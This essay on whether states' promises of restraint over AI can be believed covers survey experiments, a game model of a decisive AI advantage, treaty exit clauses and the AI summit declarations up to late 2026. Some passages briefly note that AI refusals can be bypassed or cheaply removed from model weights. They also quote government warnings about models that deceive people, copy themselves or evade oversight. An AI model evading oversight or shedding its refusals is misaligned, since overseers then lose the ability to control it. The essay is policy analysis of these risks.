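
### States that share few memberships

Two rival powers may both sit in the United Nations without either needing the other's approval. The conditions imply that quoting a rival's principles back to it will then achieve little directly. It may still work in front of third countries whose support both rivals want, or among one side's own allies. A rival accused of breaking its word can also usually appeal to national security or sovereignty, which most governments accept as respectable principles.

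Pressure from inside a country is also likely to be uneven. If only one of two rival governments has citizens, courts and allies who can quote its promises against it, that government may be trapped in a restraint that the other can drop.

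## Whether a rival would believe a promise of restraint

A rival that can't shame a government into keeping its promises has to judge whether the government will keep them anyway. Schelling pointed out that even threats depend on this kind of judgement. A soldier who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" gives his enemy a reason to stop only if the enemy believes that stopping will save him.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, used this point to explain why the United States so often fails to get its way with much weaker states. Power makes a state's threats more believable, because it expects to win if it has to fight, but makes its assurances less believable, because it can easily make another demand later. In the 1990s Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack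 whether or not it complied.

Cebul and colleagues argue that a strong state can make its promises more believable with a record of restraint. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then used treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. His diplomacy delayed an alliance between France and Russia for decades.

### What people make of a foreign promise

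In a March 2018 survey experiment, 1,028 Americans were asked to imagine advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened to act if it refused. The researchers varied which country had the stronger forces in the region and how China had behaved after agreeing with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another group of islands. Some respondents read that China had kept to the deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

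Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave way. On a scale where 4 means full confidence in China's restraint, a China with a bad record averaged 1.72 and a China with a good one 2.06. Chinese military superiority lowered confidence by 0.18, about half as much as a good record raised it. A good record did not weaken respondents' belief in China's threat, but it made them about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. It helped a strong China about as much as a weak one. Because the scale's midpoint is 2, even a China that had kept its word left respondents undecided, on average, about whether it would do so again.

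This design can't separate the effect of breaking an agreement from the effect of aggressive behaviour, because in the version where China broke its word, it had also bullied Vietnam. An experiment on 1,515 American adults in May 2024 separated the two. All participants read about a massive military buildup by either China or Japan in the 2030s. Half also learned that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment, either China's "peaceful rise" or Japan's military restraint since the Second World War.

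Learning of the broken commitment cut the share of people likely to believe China's future promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by 5 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). On a finer four-point scale, both countries lost credibility, but China lost at least twice as much. Respondents seem to have forgiven an ally more readily than a rival.

The effects of this lost belief are less clear. The survey also asked about support for the buildup, willingness to work with the country's government, and trust in that government and in its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons, four for each country, showed a significant drop, and willingness to cooperate did not fall significantly for either country. A state that people believe less but still work with has suffered little harm. If the pattern carries over to AI, a government that breaks a pledge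 would lose the most credibility with its rivals, who probably trusted it least to begin with.

A penalty at home can also reassure a rival, but only if the rival knows about it. According to Trachtenberg, Khrushchev took little account of American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. Takei and colleagues tested the point in October 2025 by giving 1,404 Americans a scenario in which a foreign leader either threatened to remove an American base from a neighbouring country by force or made no threat. In both versions the leader did nothing. The researchers asked respondents to guess how the leader's own people would react.

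Respondents expected the leader's approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat, and the drop was about the same for a democracy (27.1) and a dictatorship (30.0). When respondents judged their own president, approval was 16 points lower in Tomz's study and 22 points lower in the study by Levy and colleagues, although the scenarios are too different for a close comparison. Foreigners may therefore expect a leader to lose at least as much approval for breaking their word as the leader really would. Nobody has run this test on a promise of restraint. If foreigners expected a penalty there too, the promise would reassure them even if voters at home would hardly punish a leader for breaking it.

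All three experiments asked ordinary Americans about other countries' words. For American promises on AI, the opinions that matter most belong to Chinese officials.

### A rival that expects to fall behind for good

In these scenarios, a state that broke its word would still have to deal with the other states afterwards. Some writers expect AI to change that by giving one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it could get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect this think that advanced AI could produce new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating. They also think that, beyond a certain point, the leader could keep or widen its lead.

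Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them, while others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe both views and warn that mistaken fears could still make states quick to strike in a crisis. They see reasons to doubt that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be more likely to take such a risk if they could see a rival's AI improving itself at runaway speed.

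Patell and Guest ask how the United States could calm such fears. They call the worst one *trampling*, which means using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Two problems make a promise not to trample hard to believe.

The *power-shift* problem is that the promise has to hold when the United States is far stronger than it is today. A penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial once AI has multiplied the American economy. The *type-shift* problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because the same leaders become more aggressive once domination is within reach. Libya's experience shows why a rival might worry. Muammar Gaddafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, under another president, the United States intervened militarily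 against him.

### A worked example

Patell and Guest model the difficulty as a game between two states. State A will gain a decisive advantage, and state B must decide beforehand whether to start a war to prevent it. A is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing by trampling B, or aggressive, and B can't tell which. Before B decides, A can publicly promise not to trample it, and breaking the promise carries a penalty, *m*.

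Suppose each side loses 10 in a war, an aggressive A gains 100 by trampling B, and B loses 50 if trampled. If A holds back, both get 0. These numbers are invented, but the structure is theirs.

Once A has its advantage, B can do nothing about it. An aggressive A then gets 0 if it holds back and 100 − *m* if it dominates B, where *m* is what A loses by breaking its promise. It therefore keeps the promise only if *m* is at least 100, its whole gain from domination.

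If *m* is only 30, an aggressive A will trample B and end up with 70. It will promise restraint first, because otherwise B might attack and leave it with −10. A restrained A makes the same promise, so B learns nothing from it and has to rely on its existing opinion of A. B expects to lose 50 if A is aggressive and 10 if it goes to war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above 20 percent (10 divided by 50).

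Changing the kind of cost gives the following results for an aggressive A that already has its advantage.

| Kind of cost | Size | Value of holding back | Value of trampling B | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands or reducible | 30 | 0 | 70 | Tramples |
| Tying hands or reducible | 120 | 0 | −20 | Holds back |
| Sunk or installment | 30 | −30 | 70 | Tramples |
| Sunk or installment | 120 | −120 | −20 | Tramples |

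Sunk and installment costs again leave A's choice unchanged. Here a rival can't even use them to tell a restrained government from an aggressive one. A restrained A would pay at most 10 to avoid a war that costs it 10. An aggressive A would pay up to 110, because peace also lets it collect the 100 from domination. It would therefore match any payment a restrained A would make.

B can use a promise with a penalty to distinguish the two kinds of government only in the unusual case where an aggressive A fears being overtaken so much that it prefers immediate war to leaving its advantage unused. If the penalty is at least 110, such an A would refuse to make the promise, and B would attack.

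Patell and Guest then allow a restrained A to turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. B holds off only if it puts the chance of this at 20 percent or less, the same threshold as before. They present this as undermining an otherwise credible promise. But in their game, a penalty of 100 or more would also restrain the newly aggressive A, unless its leaders had come to value domination more than B expected. This problem is therefore worst when the penalty is already too small to restrain an aggressive A.

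### What could hold a dominant state to its word

Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty for breaking a public promise could be large enough to convince a rival. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the breach benefits the United States. Foreign governments would have little left to withhold from a country that no longer needed them. Some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a conquered one, but it probably would not be enough to make the promise believable by itself.

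Congress could raise the penalty for breaking such a promise by demanding a say before any first strike, but existing proposals would need rewriting. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. The president can also limit notice of some covert actions to eight senior members of Congress and keep extending that limit. Stricter rules would help, but they could alarm a rival by suggesting that the new weapons were nearly ready.

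Reducible costs don't depend on anybody's willingness to punish, and Patell and Guest find them among the more promising signals. The United States could give a third party something valuable and forfeit it if it trampled a rival. But if the asset were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then before trampling the rival. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to solve this problem, because the United States could house them in a country it doesn't control and still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone.

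The size of the deposit is harder to settle. An amount that Congress would approve today might mean little to a country with a decisive advantage, though the deposit could grow with the American economy. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and the country it was attacking at the same time.

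Another option is to make the punishment automatic. A system could cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was similar, since United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The data-centre system would have to resist trickery from both sides. A rival, for example, could fake evidence of an attack to disable the data centres.

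A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make trampling impossible. Developers could remove dangerous abilities from American AI systems, or train the systems to refuse any request to help dominate another country. If a rival were sure that this had worked, it would have nothing left to fear from a change of leaders. There are several reasons why it probably couldn't be sure:

- Users still get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply remove its refusals.
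- The rival would need to know that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking a large share of the computing power in the United States.
- Ordinary scientific research with AI could lead to new weapons even if the AI refused to design any.
- A system with the guarantee might help to build a successor without it.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons with built-in limits. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would have to recognise an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace only has to track its own location, so the two sides might find it easier to agree on and check. Even these missiles would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the American arsenal. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept such intrusive measures today.

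### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Some argue that a promise of restraint could still reassure a real rival, because the rival would not be certain of the danger. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. It might also expect to catch up, in which case the promise would have to hold only until then.

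In the game, B's threshold for going to war is a 20 percent chance of being trampled. Suppose B puts each of the three chances at 60 percent, assuming in each case that the earlier ones come true. The overall chance is then about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and B goes to war. If A's conduct lowers the last chance to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent and B holds off. If B were certain that A would get a decisive advantage, A would have to lower the last chance from 60 percent to 20 percent.

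The reply is persuasive as long as something can change B's opinion of A. In the game, a promise alone can't do that, because aggressive governments make the same promise. The experiment on the Diaoyu Islands suggests that a record of restraint can change B's opinion, and near the threshold a modest shift is enough. Uncertainty also has a drawback, because a rival that can't see inside American laboratories may imagine a lead that doesn't exist.

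In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation in February 2026, Mazarr gives a further reason for rivals to feel uncertain. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment offers a chance of domination. The essay proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr doesn't think the two countries trust each other enough for the pledges to work alone, and would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and systems that can survive an attack.

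In the game, that last measure reduces what B loses if A breaks its word. If the loss fell from 50 to 25, B would tolerate a 40 percent chance of A breaking its word, up from 20 percent. But much of this depends on progress staying gradual. Eight months after Mazarr's essay, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of a self-reinforcing acceleration were arguably already visible, because AI agents had become so important in building AI.

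### Leaving without breaking a promise

A promise that a rival finds believable can trap the government that made it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how governments could get out of an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI models. In this scenario, the signatories are the NATO countries and China. They can't shut down each other's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A country outside the agreement might still be able to develop frontier AI.

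Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke therefore graded possible conditions for raising or removing the cap.

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Protects sovereignty | Has worked before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the cap is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
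| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No single condition scores well on everything, so Finke combines three. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary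 events justified it.

The time limit protects a government from being stuck with a rule that no longer makes sense, because the cap doesn't continue by default. Writing the conditions later lets governments learn from the first years of the cap. They did something similar for the ozone layer, signing a general convention in 1985 and agreeing on specific limits two years later. But if companies know the end date, they can prepare to race as soon as it arrives.

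The right to withdraw covers the case where a member stays restrained while an outsider catches up. It works much like the conditional pledges that Schelling recommended. Finke based the notice period on how quickly an outsider could act once it had the chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when an outsider started building would be free again by the time it finished. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed.

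This exit also weakens the promise. A government that leaves under the rules hasn't broken its promise, so it has a defence against the loss of reputation that Finke expects to keep members in. In 2002 the United States used a clause of this kind to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. Governments don't always agree on whether an exit followed the rules, though. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other governments still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid.

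Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry more about members leaving than about members being stuck, because one departure could lead others to leave and race. Their draft has no end date and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, and they may still act against it afterwards if it tries. In Finke's scenario, though, the notice period could keep a member bound for eight months after the outsider's data centre was ready, unless the other members stopped the outsider first.

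## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The declarations that governments adopted at four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 create no legal duties, so a government can ignore one without formally withdrawing from it. The United States and Britain both changed government between the second and third summits, so we can see what happened to promises to cooperate on AI after the people who made them left office.

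### From "catastrophic" harm to "security aspects"

In the Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, the signatories traced the danger from frontier models to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that don't do what people want. They said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" companies to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous abilities. Outsiders could check only a few of their promises, such as meeting again in 2024.

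Ten of these governments and the European Union also backed work on safety testing in a side statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China did not take part.

The leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union met again in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they supported efforts to create AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. The annexed *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) states their "shared ambition to develop an international network" for this work.

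A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said a model could pose "severe" risks by helping terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. They also expected the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety by then. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

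The Paris Statement of February 2025 had a different emphasis. The 58 countries that signed it, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, wanted wider access to AI, more attention to its energy use and better information about its effects on jobs. In the text of the AI Action Summit (2025), they commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They didn't mention catastrophic or severe risks, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. Six Bletchley countries are missing from the list of signatories: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

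A year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later counted 91. In most of the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), the participants "recognize" a goal or "take note of" a project. The text never uses the word "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times, a word that doesn't appear in the Bletchley Declaration. Governments had called a deeper understanding of AI's potential risks "especially urgent" at Bletchley, but in New Delhi they wrote that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". Governments took up frontier AI again in new declarations from September 2026 on.

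| Text | US | UK | China | What the governments wrote about danger from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | "Severe" risks from weapons and from AI that evades oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Only risks to information integrity |
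| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Only "potential security aspects" |

The United States and China both signed the text with the strongest warning and the one with the weakest. Neither text set a deadline for acting on dangerous models, and China did not sign the only text that did. A shared warning about catastrophe apparently didn't keep the two countries from agreeing, perhaps because it required so little of them.

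The new American government can't be the only reason for the milder language, since the Paris signatories left catastrophic risk out of a text that the United States refused to sign. The hosts also had different aims. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France chose "Action" and India "Impact". In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford University welcomed the move away from "AI safety", although they thought Paris had missed an opportunity for global governance.

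### What the American refusal broke

Biden's administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul texts. Three weeks after Trump returned to office, his administration declined to sign the Paris Statement and, according to the Law Gazette, would not give its reasons. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to them.

Vance told the delegates that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not safety, the theme at Bletchley (transcript in Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that too much regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it would create jobs rather than replace workers. He also said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. But he offered to work with every country in the room if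 international rules encouraged AI rather than strangled it.

The Spectator headed its transcript with Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted his less-noticed qualification that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

The US refusal to sign in Paris was an obvious change of policy, but it is harder to say which promise it broke. At Bletchley, the United States had resolved to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier risks, to act "as appropriate", and to work through existing forums. Refusing to sign a statement about digital divides and energy doesn't clearly violate any of this. The Bletchley signatories had also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which Vance could have quoted in his defence. The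 Seoul plan for thresholds was more precise, but the Paris statement left it out too, so the governments that signed were badly placed to complain.

The refusal doesn't seem to have hurt the administration much at home. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called the speech powerful, and Hodges praised it too. Both writers wanted less regulation, so their praise is weak evidence of what voters as a whole thought, but the administration probably valued their support. The experiments on audience costs left open how voters treat a leader who drops a predecessor's promise, and the refusal doesn't settle that question because few Americans are likely to have heard of this one.

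Foreign governments could have punished the refusal by excluding the United States from later work or by repeatedly quoting Bletchley against it. Instead, a year later in New Delhi, they adopted a text that the United States was willing to sign and that contained almost nothing about risk. This may not have been a concession to Washington, since India had its own reasons for concentrating on access and development. Some governments may have privately come to trust American promises less, which a list of signatures wouldn't show.

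The declarations did not stop a new president from changing direction. The case is weaker evidence about what would happen if a president broke a precise promise, because the United States had hardly made any.

### Britain's change of course

Britain had more to lose by refusing, because it had hosted the first summit and presented itself as the champion of AI safety. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the Paris Statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with.

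The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentioned reports that the United States had questioned the communique's wording, which was said to refer to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Downing Street denied any connection.

The New Delhi Declaration contains less on global governance than the Paris Statement and nothing on national security, yet Britain endorsed it. If Britain had refused to sign in Paris because of its stated objections, those objections should have been at least as strong a year later. Britain and the United States also either both signed or both declined at each of the four summits. This is what we would expect if Britain was following Washington, but the two countries also share many interests, and British ministers may have thought the New Delhi text too mild to be worth refusing.

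Critics did judge Britain against its earlier position. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on trustworthy AI. Schimmelfennig's theory predicts this kind of pressure, but Dudfield could only embarrass the government. The trade body UKAI, by contrast, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would keep open the chance to work closely with American partners.

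Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name was consistent with the government's complaint that the Paris Statement had neglected security. It also changed how Britain described one of its main achievements from Bletchley, although the institute continued to test models.

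Britain's more important reversal was on a promise to its own voters. Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, according to the IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. This pledge was more precise than anything governments promised at the summits because it identified the kind of rule and its targets, though it didn't include a date.

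A year after Labour won the election, its promise had weakened to an ambition. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but that any law had to fit "within a broader global approach". The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, covered 37 bills. It mentioned no plans for further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

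The government then partly changed its mind. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, October 2026) announced that the government would consider new protections through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The AI minister said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

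On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because he worried that Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

In effect, Reynolds was arguing that the manifesto promise had become a trap. His case resembles the invented example in which A keeps its promise to test while B skips the tests. Britain is in a weak position because most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies, which could leave the British market. The European Union has imposed mandatory requirements through its AI Act, but it offers companies many more customers.

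Other politicians disagreed with Reynolds. Less than three weeks earlier, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had called for legislation, including legal powers to gain access to models. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Reynolds's party. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The October clause is also awkward for Reynolds. A power to inspect foreign companies isn't the same as a duty to test every model before release, but the government evidently thought Britain could do something on its own.

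The manifesto promise is a better test than Bletchley because the party that made it was still in office, although Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The promise had kept the subject under discussion but had not produced the law. Because it set no date, ministers could put off legislation for more than two years without admitting they had broken it. In its summary, the committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, from missing definitions of acceptable risk to weak protection for whistleblowers, but did not accuse the government of breaking the promise. The dispute was mainly about which policy was best, as Chaudoin's findings would lead us to expect among people with firm views.

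### Whether the institutions did the binding

The institutions associated with the summits have lasted better than the language. Britain's institute survived under its new name. The Trump administration kept the American one but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The network planned in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The word "safety" has gone from all three names but remains in the title of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version of the report came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

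The US administration that would not sign the Paris declaration also continued to work with Britain on frontier AI. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that British scientists were testing the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government.

One could plausibly conclude that these institutes bound governments and the declarations did not. A declaration is supposed to work by attaching a loss, *a*, to dropping a commitment. An institute instead raises *K*, the value of keeping the commitment, because it gives ministers skilled staff, early access to new models and warnings they can use. Ministers who closed it would lose these benefits even if no voter noticed or punished the broken promise.

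The institutes are weak evidence that the declarations had some effect, because governments may have wanted them anyway. Britain and the United States had both decided to set up theirs by the time of the Bletchley summit, and the leaders in Seoul promised only to support "existing and ongoing efforts". The network is better evidence, since the leaders in Seoul announced their ambition to build it and officials did so within six months. But governments could have arranged it without a summit.

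The institutions also have little power over companies. The Commons committee noted that the British institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. The institute therefore has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if its findings contradict a company's own. The network also leaves out China, so it does nothing to hold the two leading AI powers to promises they make to each other.

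Britain's institute has become a reason not to legislate. *The Guardian* reported in December 2026 that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. The more valuable that access becomes, the more a government has to lose by upsetting the companies that provide it. Such an institution can bind a government to cooperating with companies while discouraging it from imposing rules on them. Whether that is also a trap depends on whether Britain would be better off with the rules, which Reynolds and the committee disagree about.

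### Checking the promises

In Seoul, major technology companies made promises alongside governments, pledging to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models (TechRepublic, *AI Seoul Summit*). An earlier set of company promises, made to Biden's White House, has received closer scrutiny. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments since July 2023. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but these commitments remained in place.

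Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and settled disagreements with the rest of the team. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

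| What the companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 did |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Average score 34%, and eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights, the parameters of a trained model, from theft | Average score 17%, and 11 companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | Two did, OpenAI and Anthropic |

Companies had commercial reasons to advertise what their models could do, so that result doesn't show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their point for information sharing through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. This supports the view that institutions matter, because a promise to share information is easier to keep and to check when somebody has the job of receiving that information.

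The scores measure published evidence, not conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company might protect its models well and keep the details secret for good reason. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76 percent of their judgements, partly because nobody had defined what would count as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy". The White House had set up no system for monitoring the promises, so the study can't show whether companies behave better when someone is checking. Wang and colleagues proposed that companies report what they have done six months after making a promise, and say which of those actions they wouldn't have taken without it.

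Their method works on governments too. The table applies it to five of the promises from Bletchley and Seoul.

| Promise | Made at | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley | They met in Seoul |
| Build a network of safety institutes | Seoul | It first met in November 2024 |
| Publish the full scientific report before the Paris summit | Seoul | It came out in January 2025 |
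| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Seoul | The Paris Statement contains none |
| "Intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier risks | Bletchley | Too vague to score |

Governments kept the three promises that officials and scientists could carry out without restricting anyone. The missing thresholds were different, because agreeing on when a model becomes too dangerous would have raised the question of what governments would do when a company reached that point. The ministers had called the proposals an "ambition", which left them room not to deliver, and had given nobody the job of reporting on progress. A public scorecard a month before Paris would have taken very little effort and would at least have forced the governments that signed there to explain what had happened to the plan.

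## The declarations on frontier AI of late 2026

The United States, Britain and China could all endorse the New Delhi text because it contained almost nothing about the dangers of AI. Later in 2026, smaller groups of governments wrote more specific declarations. Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations in September. On 9 November, a group led by European governments signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, a different text from the Paris Statement of 2025. Six days later, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains. China signed none of the three, and the United States signed only the San Francisco Declaration.

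### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway wanted governments to keep the most capable models under control, as the Call's title indicates. The two leading AI powers did not sign it, so nobody can accuse them of breaking it.

But the United States and China had both warned at Bletchley about losing control of AI, so a Finnish or Norwegian diplomat who wanted to embarrass either of them would do better to quote that warning than the Call. Even that might have little effect, since neither power depends on Nordic approval.

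The Call may matter more as a step towards later texts. The Paris signatories listed it among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for their own, along with the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September and companies' promises in Seoul. Supporters of the European Union's enlargement also built each text on the one before, but this approach puts pressure only on governments that keep signing.

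### Who signed in Paris

Official copies of the Paris Declaration list different governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the signing, listed six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

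The Dutch list also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. Google DeepMind, which backed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley, is on neither.

The wording also differs in one place. In the Dutch copy, the signatories want "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy omits "verification". A signatory that disliked inspections could use this omission to argue that it never agreed to prioritize them, much as Schelling's negotiators muddled a pledge by finding several meanings in it.

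At all four earlier summits, Britain and the United States had either both signed or both declined. This time Britain signed without the United States, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply follow Washington on AI. It also accepted much stronger language than it had in New Delhi. The Paris signatories wrote of dangerous misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of "model misalignment, including loss of control".

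### How strong the Paris promises are

The signatories used several verbs, and they "commit" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others. The table sorts the main clauses.

| Verb | Who | What | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | All signatories | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Anyone, once it exists |
| Commit | All signatories | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | Those authorities and the evaluators |
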